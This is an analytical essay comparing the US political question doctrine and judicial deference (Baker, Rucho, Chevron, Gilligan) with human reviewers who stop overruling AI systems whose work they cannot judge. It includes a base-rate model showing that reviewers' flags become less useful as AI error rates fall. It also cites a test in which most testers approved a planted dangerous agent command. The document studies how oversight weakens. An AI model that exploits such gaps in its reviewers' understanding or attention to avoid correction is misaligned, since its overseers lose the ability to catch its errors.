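# Competence-based deference in AI oversight and the political question doctrine

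## What the political question doctrine is and how people oversee AI

Under the political question doctrine, federal courts in the United States decline to decide certain constitutional disputes and leave them to another branch of government, usually Congress or the President. One of several reasons judges give is that the law has no workable standard for telling a permissible act from an impermissible one. Similarly, people who check an AI system's work in a field they do not know well may be unable to tell whether its output is right, and may let it through.

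Competence-based deference means letting a decision stand because the overseer thinks it is less able to judge the decision than the party that made it. An overseer is any person or body whose job is to check another's decisions, such as a court or a human reviewer of AI. To overrule a decision is to replace or block it.

### Judicial review and its dependence on others

Judicial review is the power of courts to decide whether the acts of the other branches conform to the Constitution. No clause of the Constitution expressly grants this power. Alexander Hamilton made the classic early argument for it in *The Federalist 78* (1788). He reasoned that Congress holds only delegated authority, and that an act outside the terms of a delegation is void. Someone has to compare the statute with the Constitution and decide which prevails, and he argued that this falls to the courts because interpreting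 laws is their ordinary work. Hamilton denied that this put judges above legislators, since in his view both stand below the people who adopted the Constitution.

The same essay contains the standard account of why courts are weak. The executive holds the sword and the legislature the purse, while the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". A court can declare an act void, but it depends on the executive to enforce the ruling.

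That dependence is easy to see at present. *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) reports an Associated Press review of court records from the first 15 months of the second Trump administration. District judges found that the administration had violated an order in at least 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which courts had at least temporarily blocked its actions. Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31. However, in 15 of the lawsuits a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited the judge's efforts to correct or punish the violation, or did both, and the White House maintains that it obeys lawful rulings. Still, former judges and legal scholars could recall at most a few such violations over a full term of other recent administrations.

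### From Marbury to Baker

The doctrine has its root in the case that established judicial review. In 1801 the outgoing President, John Adams, appointed William Marbury a justice of the peace, but the new Secretary of State, James Madison, refused to hand over the signed commission. Marbury asked the Supreme Court to order its delivery. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Marbury v. Madison*, Madison did not appear, apparently because he believed the Court had no power to compel him. Chief Justice John Marshall held in 1803 that Marbury had a right to the commission and to a legal remedy, but that the Court could not supply the remedy because the statute that let Marbury start his case there conflicted with the Constitution and was void.

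In reaching that result, Marshall divided executive acts into two classes. If a law imposes a specific duty on an official and a person's rights depend on it, the injured person may go to court. If the Constitution leaves a matter to the President's discretion, such as the choice of a nominee, the act is "only politically examinable" (National Archives, *Marbury v. Madison*). This was narrower than the modern doctrine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Political Question Doctrine* (2022), Marshall meant only that some decisions are discretionary, so nobody has an enforceable legal right at stake. Under the modern doctrine, courts can turn away a person who does claim a constitutional right.

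The move towards the later doctrine began with a small rebellion in Rhode Island. In 1841 the state was still governed under a royal charter of 1663, and few people other than landowners could vote. Reformers held a convention without the legislature's authority, put a new constitution to a popular vote, declared that a majority had adopted it, and elected Thomas Dorr governor. The charter government declared martial law, and its militiamen broke into the house of Martin Luther, one of Dorr's supporters. Luther sued them for trespass. Whether they had trespassed depended on which of the two governments was lawful in June 1842.

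In *Luther v. Borden* (1849), the Supreme Court refused to decide which of two rival governments in Rhode Island was the lawful one. Chief Justice Roger Taney based part of his reasoning on how the Constitution divides power. The Constitution guarantees every state a republican form of government, and Taney read that guarantee as leaving Congress to decide which government a state has. Congress had given part of that decision to the President in a 1795 statute on calling out the militia.

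The rest of the reasoning was about what a court can do. No earlier law specified who was entitled to vote on the new constitution. Even if the judges applied the old rule and counted only landowners, they could not order a census of them or call in every voter for questioning. Witnesses would contradict one another, and since juries decide such facts, one jury might find that the new constitution had won its majority and another that it had not. Taney asked how long the people of Rhode Island would have had to wait to learn what government they were living under.

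For about a century afterwards, the Court turned away claims under the guarantee of republican government, and it came to treat challenges to electoral districts the same way. In *Colegrove v. Green* (1946), three justices, in the leading opinion, declined to enter what they called a political thicket. The Congressional Research Service, in a later part of the same series, quotes the Court as later saying that this approach "left pervasive malapportionment unchecked".

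*Baker v. Carr* (1962) changed course. Tennessee was still apportioning its legislature under a 1901 statute, although the number of eligible voters had since grown from 487,380 to 2,092,891 and had shifted between counties. Voters in the underrepresented counties sued. A lower court dismissed the suit as a political question, and the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to two. Justice William Brennan went back over the earlier cases and drew from them six features, any one of which can make a question political. In plain words, they are:

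1. The text of the Constitution gives the issue to another branch.
2. Courts have no "judicially discoverable and manageable standards" for resolving it.
3. A court could not decide it without first making a policy choice of a kind that is not for judges.
4. A court could not decide it independently without showing a lack of respect for another branch.
5. There is an unusual need to stand by a political decision already made.
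6. Different branches might embarrass the government by giving different answers to the same question.

Only the second factor has a close counterpart in the review of AI. For any overseer, a manageable standard is a test that they can apply with reasonable effort and that separates acceptable from unacceptable decisions well enough to act on. The dispute over apportionment was as political as it had been in 1946, but Tennessee's voters won largely because they had such a standard. They relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's promise of equal protection, for which Brennan thought the standards "well developed and familiar", rather than the guarantee of republican government, which lacked them.

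A question that falls under the doctrine is nonjusticiable, which means unsuitable for a court to resolve. The Supreme Court's *Baker v. Carr* (1962) distinguishes this from a lack of jurisdiction, where a court has no authority over the case. A court considering justiciability examines the case to decide whether it can identify the duty the defendant supposedly owes, determine whether the defendant broke it, and frame a remedy. Refusing to resolve the question is therefore itself a judgment, and the court has to give reasons for it.

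How the factors fit together remains unsettled. The Congressional Research Service's 2014 report, *The Political Question Doctrine*, notes that a plurality of justices later thought the six were probably in descending order of importance and clarity. In practice the first two overlap. For example, Walter Nixon, a federal judge whom the Senate had removed from office, objected that a committee had heard the evidence instead of the full Senate. In 1993 the Court found the word "try" in the Constitution too imprecise to give judges a standard, and it treated that imprecision as further evidence that the Constitution had left the matter to the Senate.

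Scholars also disagree about the doctrine's basis. On the classical view, a court may decline to decide a question only when the Constitution assigns it to another branch. The legal scholar Alexander Bickel thought courts could also decline out of prudence, and he traced the doctrine to "the Court's sense of lack of capacity". The Supreme Court has rarely used the doctrine. Between *Baker* and the end of 2014, a majority dismissed only two cases on this ground, though *Rucho v. Common Cause* extended it to partisan gerrymandering in 2019.

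### What a reviewer of AI does

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when its processes, outputs or context of use create a risk. A reviewer is a person who oversees particular outputs or actions by checking them, and who has the power to reject or change them. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk.

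Human oversight of AI varies by setting. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps by running commands and using software tools, may show a person a command before running it, and the person approves or refuses it. In software development, a reviewer reads a change the AI has written and decides whether it goes into the product. In other settings, the system only makes recommendations. Gaube and colleagues discuss a tool that checks images of the head for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist reviews the flags and makes the medical decision, and a senior radiologist may audit those decisions afterwards.

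A reviewer overrules the AI by refusing the command, sending the code back or rewriting it, or entering a different diagnosis. People further from the work can intervene more broadly, for instance by having developers retrain a system whose accuracy has drifted, but this affects only future outputs.

To overrule well, a reviewer needs enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to do something about it. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, which produces only an illusion of control. A reviewer can also have control without understanding. Someone facing a permission prompt can stop the command on the screen with one click but may have no idea what the command does.

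More capable systems widen that gap. Gaube and colleagues point to the scale, complexity and opacity of current AI, to agents that act on their own across several steps, and to models whose effectiveness changes over time. A mistake in the third step of a long task may become visible only in the twentieth, after the reviewer has approved everything in between. Once a system does work that the reviewer could not do, such as writing a difficult piece of code, the reviewer can no longer compare it with what they would have done and has to rely on tests, the system's own explanation, or its past record. The remaining mistakes also tend to be harder to spot, because a better system makes fewer obvious ones.

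### Approval rate, compliance rate and coverage

The approval rate is the share of submitted decisions that the overseer allows. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, described a 2026 test by the AI company Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers worked through an agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Since 13.6% of the testers refused it, the approval rate for that command was about 86%.

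Compliance rate is the share of an overseer's corrections that the overseen party carries out, so it counts only cases in which the overseer objected. A federal judge in New Jersey demanded an accounting of how the government had treated court orders in immigration detention cases. The resulting review found 52 violations across 547 cases, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary, *ICE and immigration judges refuse to comply with habeas orders*. If each case involved one order and at most one violation, the compliance rate would be about 90%. Even this rough figure required a special inquiry. Writers at Lawfare point out that the federal courts' document system has no code for a violated order, and that in some of the New Jersey cases the judges would probably never have known of the violation if the government had not admitted it.

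Coverage is the share of all decisions on which the overseer used its own judgment. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes to a company's software in a month, and the reviewer reads 300 of them closely and approves the other 700 without reading them. Coverage is 30%, but the 700 unread changes still count towards the approval rate.

### The comparison

A judge who finds no manageable standard for a constitutional question declines to rule on it, and the other branch's decision stands. Similarly, a reviewer who finds a domain too difficult to judge may stop overruling the AI there, and the AI's decisions stand. A domain is a class of decisions that call for the same kind of knowledge, such as database security or tax law. In both cases, the overseer stops using its own judgment in a whole domain, but it still overrules decisions in other domains and may keep its formal powers. Judges publish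 an opinion that says what they will not decide and why, whereas a reviewer can withdraw silently by continuing to approve the AI's prompts, perhaps without ever having decided to stop judging them.

No published work appears to make this comparison directly, so it has to be assembled from legal scholarship and research on human oversight. The closest writing draws on administrative law, the law governing government agencies. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes agencies that become too sophisticated for generalist overseers such as courts to follow. *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026), an essay in The Regulatory Review, discusses the federal statute that forbids agencies to act in an "arbitrary and capricious" way. It observes that scholars have long known that judges find this rule hard to enforce, but assumed that the decision-makers under review were human.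 In administrative law, courts mostly continue to review decisions, however imperfectly. A judge who doubts their own grasp of an agency's science can still ask whether the agency explained itself and send the decision back if it did not, whereas a judge who finds a political question leaves the decision in place.

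## When a standard is manageable, for a judge and for a reviewer

In *Baker v. Carr*, Justice Brennan listed a lack of manageable standards as one reason to turn a case away, but he did not define the term. In *Judicially Manageable Standards and Constitutional Meaning* (2006), the legal scholar Richard Fallon wrote that, as far as he knew, the Supreme Court had never tried to define it. He went through the justices' opinions to work out what they look for in practice.

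### Fallon's criteria

Judges usually have to write the standard themselves. They can apply the rule that a President must be at least 35 as written, but the guarantee of equal protection gives them too little guidance, so they devise a test for it and then consider whether that test is manageable. The test does not have to match the Constitution's meaning exactly. For example, courts uphold a prison's punishment of an inmate if "some evidence" supports it. Officials who knowingly punish an innocent inmate violate the Constitution even if they can point to some evidence, so the test will miss some violations. Judges accept this partly because it is much easier to check whether a file contains evidence than to find out whether the officials were right.

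A test must first be intelligible, and judges disagree about whether some tests are. In some cases they weigh the burden a state law puts on interstate commerce against the law's local benefits. Justice Antonin Scalia compared this to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy", but most of his colleagues thought the weighing made sense and continued to do it.

Fallon also found four practical criteria, each of which a test can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

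- Judges can use the test to sort cases without being arbitrary. The Court once distinguished direct from indirect effects on interstate commerce. In many cases nobody could say which was which, however well informed they were, and by the late 1930s most of the justices wanted to abandon the distinction.
- Different judges would reach similar and predictable results.
- Judges can find out the facts they need. During the Vietnam War, a federal appeals court declined to decide whether a military operation had escalated the war, because judges lacked military knowledge and sat thousands of miles from the fighting.
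- The test helps judges choose a remedy. After National Guard troops killed civilians at Kent State University in Ohio, a group of plaintiffs asked a court to order changes in the Guard's organisation and supervision. Chief Justice Warren Burger thought judges lacked the practical competence to design them.

A standard can be manageable without being precise. Informed people would usually agree on whether a driver had broken a ban on unreasonably unsafe speeds, even though that ban leaves much more to judgment than a 65-mile-per-hour limit does. Constitutional law contains many similar tests.

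The criteria do not specify how much predictability or factual certainty is enough. Fallon argues that the justices settle this by asking whether the benefits of hearing such cases outweigh the drawbacks, and that they have never specified which ones count. The answer also varies with what is at stake. Scalia wrote that courts might accept "a modest degree of unmanageability" to enforce a command as clear as the ban on race discrimination, but not to enforce a doubtful one. Fallon observes that this final judgment is too open-ended to meet the Court's demand for manageable standards. He does not call that a contradiction, because the demand applies only to the rules for deciding cases, and no rule can govern its own application. Still, the criteria are fairly settled only up to the last step, where the justices use their discretion.

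### Partisan gerrymandering from Bandemer to Rucho

A party that controls a state legislature can draw electoral districts to keep itself in power, a practice called partisan gerrymandering. Its mapmakers pack many of the other party's voters into a few districts, which that party wins by huge margins, and spread the rest so thinly that they lose everywhere else. In 1986 the Supreme Court accepted challenges to this practice, although the justices had not agreed on a test for deciding them. By 2019 the Court was refusing such challenges because it still had no test.

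In Indiana's 1982 elections, under a map Republicans had drawn, Democratic candidates for the state House received 51.9% of the vote and 43 of the 100 seats. Democrats challenged the map and lost in the Supreme Court in *Davis v. Bandemer* (1986). Six justices held that federal courcould hear the challenge, but no majority agreed on how to decide it. Four of the six wanted proof that the mapmakers had meant to discriminate against a political group and had caused it a lasting loss of influence, which one bad election could not prove. The other two would have asked whether the mapmakers had distorted the boundaries deliberately and arbitrarily for illegitimate ends. The remaining three justices saw no manageable standard.

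In that case, the two sides gave the trial court conflicting statistical evidence. The court relied on none of it because it did not "wish to choose which statistician is more credible or less credible", but it still struck down the map, based mainly on the 1982 results. A reviewer of AI might recognise this way of handling conflicting evidence.

For the next 18 years, lower courts applied the four justices' test and almost always refused to intervene. Then Democrats in Pennsylvania challenged a congressional map, and in *Vieth v. Jubelirer* (2004) the Supreme Court justices split again. Scalia, writing for four justices, wanted to end such lawsuits altogether. He assumed that excessive partisanship in districting is unlawful but saw no manageable way for a court to tell when it was excessive. He also thought the benefit of regular judicial involvement did not justify the delay and uncertainty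 it would cause or the partisan hostility it would bring on the courts. The four dissenters thought it did, and they proposed three different tests.

Justice Anthony Kennedy cast the deciding vote. He agreed that the Court had to dismiss the case, because there was no generally accepted idea of fair districting, and without one nothing would limit what judges did. Even a neutral-sounding rule can favour a party. A requirement that districts be compact tends to help Republicans, because Democrats are more likely to live in densely populated areas. But Kennedy refused to bar all future claims. He wrote that a workable standard might still emerge, and that ruling out intervention altogether could damage confidence in the courts as much as intervening too early.

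Scalia replied that a court cannot rule against people for failing to meet a standard it cannot state. He also thought that leaving the question open, as Kennedy did, would do harm, because politicians have less reason to fix a problem while the courts pretend to offer help. The same risk exists in AI review. If an organisation believes a reviewer is checking the work, it has less reason to pay for a check that would catch the errors.

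In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal courts cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering. The case concerned two congressional maps. In North Carolina, Republican leaders told their mapmaker to preserve the party's hold on 10 of the state's 13 seats, and one of them said he had settled for 10 only because he did not believe 11 was possible. In Maryland, Democrats needed to remove about 10,000 people from one district to equalise populations. They moved about 360,000 out and 350,000 in, and a reliably Republican seat became a Democratic one.

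Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the premise that some partisanship in districting is lawful. A court can forbid racial discrimination outright and use arithmetic to check whether districts have equal populations, but here it would have to decide how much partisanship is too much. It would first have to decide what makes a map fair. A fair map might have as many competitive districts as possible, allocate seats roughly in proportion to votes, or follow traditional criteria such as keeping counties whole. These aims conflict, and Roberts found no basis in the Constitution for choosing between them.

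He also doubted that judges could predict how long a party's advantage would last, as the North Carolina trial court's test required. Earlier predictions had gone badly wrong. Indiana's Democrats took control of the state House in 1990, four years after they lost *Bandemer*. Pennsylvania's Democrats held 7 of the state's 19 congressional seats when they lost *Vieth* and 11 two years later.

### Computer-generated comparison maps

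Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, answered, "What it says can't be done has been done." In the previous few years, federal courts in several states had largely converged on one test and used it to strike down both Republican and Democratic maps. Voters challenging a map had to prove that the mapmakers' main purpose was to entrench their own party, and that the map substantially weakened the other side's votes. If the voters proved both, the state had to offer a legitimate, non-partisan explanation or lose.

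In North Carolina the proof of the map's effect came mostly from computer-generated comparison maps. An expert programs a computer to draw thousands of random districting maps that fit the state's geography and meet its declared criteria, except partisan gain. For each map, the expert uses precinct-level votes from past elections to work out how many seats each party would have won, then ranks the maps from most Republican to most Democratic and sees where the real one falls. One would expect it to fall near the middle if nobody had sought an advantage, so a position at the far end is hard to explain unless somebody did.

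One expert drew 3,000 maps. Every one would have elected at least one more Democrat than the real map, and 77% would have elected three or four more. A second expert, who used more generic criteria such as compactness, drew 24,518 maps, and over 99% would have elected at least one more Democrat.

Roberts objected that the baseline depended on criteria that vary between states and that the gerrymanderers supply, so an identical map could be lawful or unlawful depending on its makers' stated aims. He also asked whether, even with an agreed baseline, a map 20% away from the middle map would be acceptable, or 40%, or 60%. Kagan thought using the state's own criteria was an advantage because it keeps judges' ideas of fairness out of the comparison. On degree, her first answer was "This much is too much," meaning that the Court could at least have forbidden any map as bad as these two.

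### A finding or a choice?

The majority could fairly say that the Constitution contains no numerical threshold. The comparison maps turn part of the dispute into a question of fact, since anyone can check how the real map ranks against 3,000 others, but someone still has to decide where in that ranking a map becomes unlawful. Roberts argued that when judges decide matters of degree in other fields, such as antitrust law, they have a statute or a long legal tradition to guide them. Kagan replied that judges had written most of that guidance themselves, case by case, and could have done the same here.

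In the North Carolina case, though, the exact position of the line hardly mattered, because a map more extreme than all 3,000 alternatives is on the wrong side of any line a court would be likely to draw. The majority itself called the two maps "blatant examples" of partisanship, so it had not found that judges were unable to tell them from ordinary maps. It declined to begin hearing cases that it expected to return with every round of districting and often to be closer. The majority was weighing benefits against drawbacks, as Scalia did openly in *Vieth*, and in this sense the lack of a standard was largely a choice.

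The choice had some basis. The lower courts had converged over a few years in cases about extreme maps, and they might not have agreed about moderate ones, where predictability matters most. Fallon's 2006 position can be read as supporting or opposing the choice. He regarded a ruling that no manageable standard exists as partly a judicial failure, since devising one is the judges' job, but he added that enforcing an unmanageable standard might be worse.

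*Rucho* is also the closest legal match to a reviewer who gives up because a domain is too hard. Fallon's *Political Questions and the Ultra Vires Conundrum* (2020) points out that in its two earlier modern dismissals the Court relied on a clause giving the matter to Congress or the Senate. In *Rucho* it relied entirely on the lack of standards, and it named no other body with a duty to enforce the constitutional rights the voters had invoked. The majority mentioned Congress, state courts and independent districting commissions, but only as bodies that could act if they wished.

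### The reviewer's equivalent

Fallon's practical criteria also apply fairly easily to a reviewer of AI. Two reviewers who read the same code may disagree about whether it is safe. A reviewer may have no access to the systems the code will run on, or may see that a design is wrong without knowing what to replace it with. The final weighing of costs and benefits applies too, and a reviewer can write it down.

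Suppose the AI gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong. The reviewer flags a share *h* of the wrong outputs, which is the catch rate, and also flags a share *f* of the correct ones by mistake, which is the false-alarm rate. Of all outputs, then, *eh* are wrong and flagged, and (1 − *e*)*f* are correct and flagged. The chance that a flagged output really is wrong is therefore:

*eh* / (*eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

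The table describes a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct outputs. It shows how their flags change when the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%.

| Per 1,000 outputs | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs flagged | 60 | 6 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 180 | 198 |
| Chance that a flagged output is wrong | 25% | about 3% |

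The reviewer reads as carefully as before, catches the same share of errors and wrongly flags the same 20% of correct work, but now only about one flag in 34 is right, down from one in four. To get back to one in four with the same catch rate, they would have to cut that 20% to about 1.8%, roughly an elevenfold reduction.

Whether a 3% chance is enough to act on depends on the stakes. Let *M* be the harm done by letting an error through and *C* the harm done by overruling a correct output. Overruling the flagged outputs is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes, so *ehM* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*fC*. In the first case, 60*M* must exceed 180*C*, so a missed error must be more than 3 times as harmful as a mistaken overruling. In the second case, 6*M* must exceed 198*C*, so a missed error must be more than 33 times as harmful.

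Suppose mistakenly overruling the AI wastes one hour of work. If a suspected bug would take eight hours to repair later, overruling the AI is worthwhile when it is wrong 10% of the time, but not once its error rate falls to 1%. If a suspected flaw would expose customers' records and take thousands of hours to put right, overruling is worthwhile at both error rates. The same reviewer, with the same skill and the same AI, can therefore have a manageable standard for security flaws but not for minor bugs. Scalia's remark about tolerating some unmanageability for the sake of an important command follows the same logic.

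An organisation must also pay for the outputs to be read. If a missed error does 100 times as much harm as a mistaken overruling, the reviewer's work is worth as much per output read as avoiding about 5.8 mistaken overrulings when the AI errs 10% of the time, and about 0.4 when it errs 1% of the time. If the reading costs the same in both cases, the organisation may find it worth paying for in the first but not in the second.

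These figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that overruling a wrong output corrects it. If the replacement is wrong half the time, the threshold doubles from 33 to 66. The catch rate may also fall as the AI's errors become subtler, and a drop from 60% to 30% would double the threshold too. But reviewers can respond by flagging an output only when they are more confident it is wrong. If a reviewer catches 30% of errors and wrongly flags just 2% of correct outputs, the threshold is below 7, even when the AI errs only 1% of the time.

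If a reviewer flags wrong and correct outputs at the same rate, so that *h* equals *f*, a flagged output is no more likely to be wrong than any other. The reviewer then has no standard in the fullest sense, and no reason to overrule the flagged outputs in particular, however high the stakes. Measurement can show whether this is the case. When *h* is greater than *f*, the reviewer can tell good work from bad to some extent, and giving up means deciding that this ability is not worth using. A reviewer who says that a domain is beyond them could mean that they have no such ability or that they have too little to be worth using.

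### Two hard cases

Suppose an AI system decides which small businesses receive a loan, and nobody can tell a good decision from a bad one until the borrower repays or defaults a year later. The reviewer has no manageable standard when the decision is made, and by the time the outcome provides a good one, the lender has already paid out the money. The definition of a manageable standard must therefore also require that the reviewer can apply the test while there is still time to act on the result. If the lender can delay a loan or pay it out in stages, the reviewer regains some of that time.

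The results do arrive in time to help decide whether the system should keep making loans, but they are weaker evidence than they look. If 1% of the system's loans are bad and it makes 100 a year, there is a 37% chance that a year passes without a bad one. The lender also never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. The four-justice plurality in *Bandemer* had a similar problem in mind when it refused to treat one election as proof of lasting harm.

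The other hard case is work that a reviewer can check only by redoing it. If an AI system prepares a large company's tax return, for example, a reviewer can confirm the total only by preparing a second return from the same records. Taney faced a similar problem in *Luther v. Borden*, where the Court could have learned who won the vote only by more or less holding it again. Not all difficult work is like this, since a computer can quickly check a fully formalised mathematical proof, however long the proof took to find.

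A reviewer can test the tax return by preparing it a second time, but the test may cost too much. If the second return is always right, preparing it is worthwhile when the AI's error rate multiplied by the cost of an error exceeds the cost of the work. At an error rate of 10%, an error has to cost more than 10 times as much as preparing the return, and at 1% it has to cost more than 100 times as much. Here too, the reviewer can lose a manageable standard as the AI's error rate falls, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same.

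The second return will sometimes be wrong too. If the AI errs on 1% of returns and the human on 5%, the AI is wrong in only about one disagreement in six. A reviewer who always trusted their own figure would make the returns worse overall, so they have to look for the mistake whenever the two returns disagree, which adds work.

The reviewer could instead repeat only a sample. Redoing 50 returns out of 1,000 leaves about 95% of the errors in place, but it gives some evidence of how often the system is wrong. That evidence gets weaker as the system improves. At an error rate of 1%, a sample of 50 would contain no errors about 60% of the time.

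## Deferring for lack of competence and other reasons for not overruling

A reviewer with no manageable standard has a reason to stop overruling the AI, but overseers also let decisions stand for other reasons. They may agree with the decision, believe another body should make it, lack the knowledge to judge it, lack the time, expect to be ignored, or not have looked at it. Only a lack of knowledge leads to competence-based deference, though the other five reasons can look the same from the outside.

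### Six reasons for letting a decision stand

Suppose an AI agent proposes a change to the way a company's database checks who may read customer records, and the reviewer approves it.

The reviewer may have read the change and agreed with it. Judges, too, often uphold a decision because they think it is right, sometimes only after being persuaded. When the Supreme Court first discussed *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a dispute over air pollution rules, Chief Justice Warren Burger voted against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). He changed sides after reading a colleague's draft opinion, writing that he was "now persuaded". *Environmental Law in the Supreme Court* (Percival, 2005) describes this exchange, drawing on Justice Harry Blackmun's papers.

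A reviewer may also decline to overrule a decision because they think it belongs to someone else. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), a taxpayer argued that a tax law was void because the President had signed a different text from the one Congress passed, and offered Congress's journals as proof. The Supreme Court refused to use the journals to question the text, which the presiding officers of both houses had certified with their signatures. The Court was not deferring for lack of competence, since judges can compare two documents as well as anyone. Similarly, a security reviewer may notice that a database change keeps customer records for longer, and leave that point to the legal department.

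A reviewer who does not understand database permissions may assume that the AI does. According to Justice Blackmun's notes, Justice John Paul Stevens took a similar approach when the justices discussed *Chevron*, telling them, "When I am so confused, I go with the Agency."

Another reviewer could have judged the change in an hour but has 40 more to clear by the end of the day. In 1971 Ohio asked the Supreme Court to try its case against chemical companies that were discharging mercury into Lake Erie. Chief Justice Burger warned that the Court might have to appoint three special masters, at least one of them a scientist, to gather evidence on its behalf. Justice Hugo Black said the Court "would be snowed under". The Court refused to take the case and left Ohio to sue in a state court.

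A reviewer may also defer because they expect to be ignored. If managers have released the last three changes over the reviewer's objections, the reviewer may approve the fourth to avoid a pointless argument. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), a Black citizen of Alabama asked the federal courts to order officials to register him and thousands of other Black voters. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Supreme Court majority, reasoned that if the white population was as determined to keep Black citizens from voting as the lawsuit alleged, adding names to a list would achieve nothing unless the court also supervised the elections.

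Finally, the reviewer may have clicked "approve" without opening the change. The nearest equivalent at the Supreme Court is how it chooses cases. In 1972 five justices began pooling their clerks, so that one clerk's memorandum on a request for review served all five. A justice could then vote to turn a case away after reading only the memorandum, and the lower court's decision would stand.

All six reviewers leave the same record, which shows that they approved the change and when. Even the reasons that courts publish can be incomplete. The unanimous opinion in *Chevron*, which Stevens wrote and Burger joined, does not reveal that Stevens had been confused and Burger had changed his mind. Outsiders learned this only after the Library of Congress released Blackmun's papers in 2004, 20 years after the decision. Few reviewers of AI keep comparable notes.

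Several reasons can also apply at once. In the Ohio case, Justice John Harlan doubted that the Court had the capacity to control pollution, while Justice Thurgood Marshall worried that taking the case would let Congress and the administration "off the hook". Blackmun was wary of helping ambitious state politicians.

### The two grounds in Gilligan v. Morgan

The Supreme Court's clearest statement about its own lack of competence is in *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973), the case about the Kent State shootings of May 1970. An appeals court let the students who sued pursue one claim, that the Ohio National Guard's training, weapons and orders led its troops to use fatal force when less force would have restored order. The students wanted a judge to assess the Guard's training, weapons and orders and then keep it under continuing supervision.

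By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the students who sued had left the university, the officials they sued had left office, and the Guard had rewritten its rules on the use of force. Four justices would have dismissed the case as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to settle. The other five held that it was not a case for the courts to decide.

In a later part of its series on the doctrine, the Congressional Research Service separates two grounds in Burger's majority opinion. The first is that the text of the Constitution gives Congress the power to organise, arm and discipline the militia. The second is that running a military force takes complex professional judgment, and Burger found it hard to think of any government activity in which courts had "less competence".

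A lack of competence can be temporary in a way that a lack of authority usually is not. The Constitution would still give the militia to Congress even if every federal judge were a retired general. Judges would know little about crowd control whatever the Constitution said about the militia, but they could appoint experts to advise them, as Burger had considered doing in the Ohio case.

It is hard to say how much each ground contributed. The official summary of the Supreme Court's decision in *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973) bases the holding on responsibilities that the Constitution gives to the other branches, and does not mention competence. A later case also suggests that a lack of competence was not enough on its own. In *Rostker v. Goldberg* (1981), plaintiffs objected that the military draft excluded women. The Court repeated the remark about competence, as FindLaw notes, but it still decided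 the constitutional question. Because it knew little about military matters, it reviewed the policy leniently, and it upheld the policy.

The remedy probably mattered too. The plaintiffs in *Rostker* wanted a ruling on a single policy, while the students in *Gilligan* wanted a judge to supervise the Guard's training indefinitely. The Court refused to allow that supervision, but Burger's opinion left courts free to hear claims about specific unlawful acts by soldiers. A year later, the Court allowed the families of students killed at Kent State to sue the governor and Guard officers for damages.

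A reviewer of AI can similarly defer on designs but still judge incidents. Someone who doesn't know how an AI system should design a database's access controls may still be able to tell that it has sent one customer's records to another. However, by the time they can judge the incident, the harm has happened.

### Deference by degree

Courts that doubt their competence defer in part more often than they decline to decide the case. *Chevron*, *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983) and *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) show how much of its own judgment a court can keep when it defers.

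In *Chevron*, the law required a permit for large new sources of pollution in areas with poor air quality, and the justices had to decide what counted as a "source". If it meant each piece of equipment, a company that replaced a large boiler would need a permit. The EPA read it as the whole plant, so a company could often avoid the permit if the plant's total emissions did not rise significantly. The Court upheld this reading and set out a two-step test. A court first asks whether the statute settles the question and, if so, applies the statute. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, the court must accept the agency's reading if it is permissible. McKinney's *From Justice Stevens’ Papers* describes an earlier draft, which said that a court can uphold a reading it would not have chosen itself.

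In *Baltimore Gas*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste in permanent storage would release no radiation. An appeals court struck down the rule because it kept the boards from weighing the uncertainty in that assumption. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. But it still checked that the Commission had considered the uncertainty, disclosed it, and explained why the assumption was reasonable for its limited purpose.

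Caputo describes a general pattern in which overseers review procedure instead of substance, and often ask whether a decision is plausible rather than whether it is correct. For AI, the equivalent is a reviewer who reads the system's explanation and test results but does not try to judge the code. This takes less expertise, but it depends on an honest explanation and good tests.

*Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*. Fishing companies had challenged a rule that made them pay for the observers they had to carry on their boats. The Court held that judges must use their own judgment about what a statute means. They may learn from the agency's view, but it does not bind them. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected the argument from competence, writing that courts, not agencies, have special competence in resolving unclear statutes. He left in place the more lenient review of agencies' factual findings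 and policy choices.

| Case | What the court still judges | What it leaves to the other body | Similar approach in AI review |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gilligan* | Whether the question is one for courts | How to train, arm and command the Guard | Reviewing nothing in the domain |
| *Baltimore Gas* | Whether the agency considered the uncertainty and explained itself | The scientific prediction | Checking the explanation and tests, but not the code |
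| *Chevron* | Whether the statute is clear, and whether the agency's reading is permissible | The choice between permissible readings | Rejecting only designs that no competent engineer would accept |
| *Loper Bright* | What the statute means | Much of the judgment about facts and policy | Reading the AI's advice, then deciding independently |

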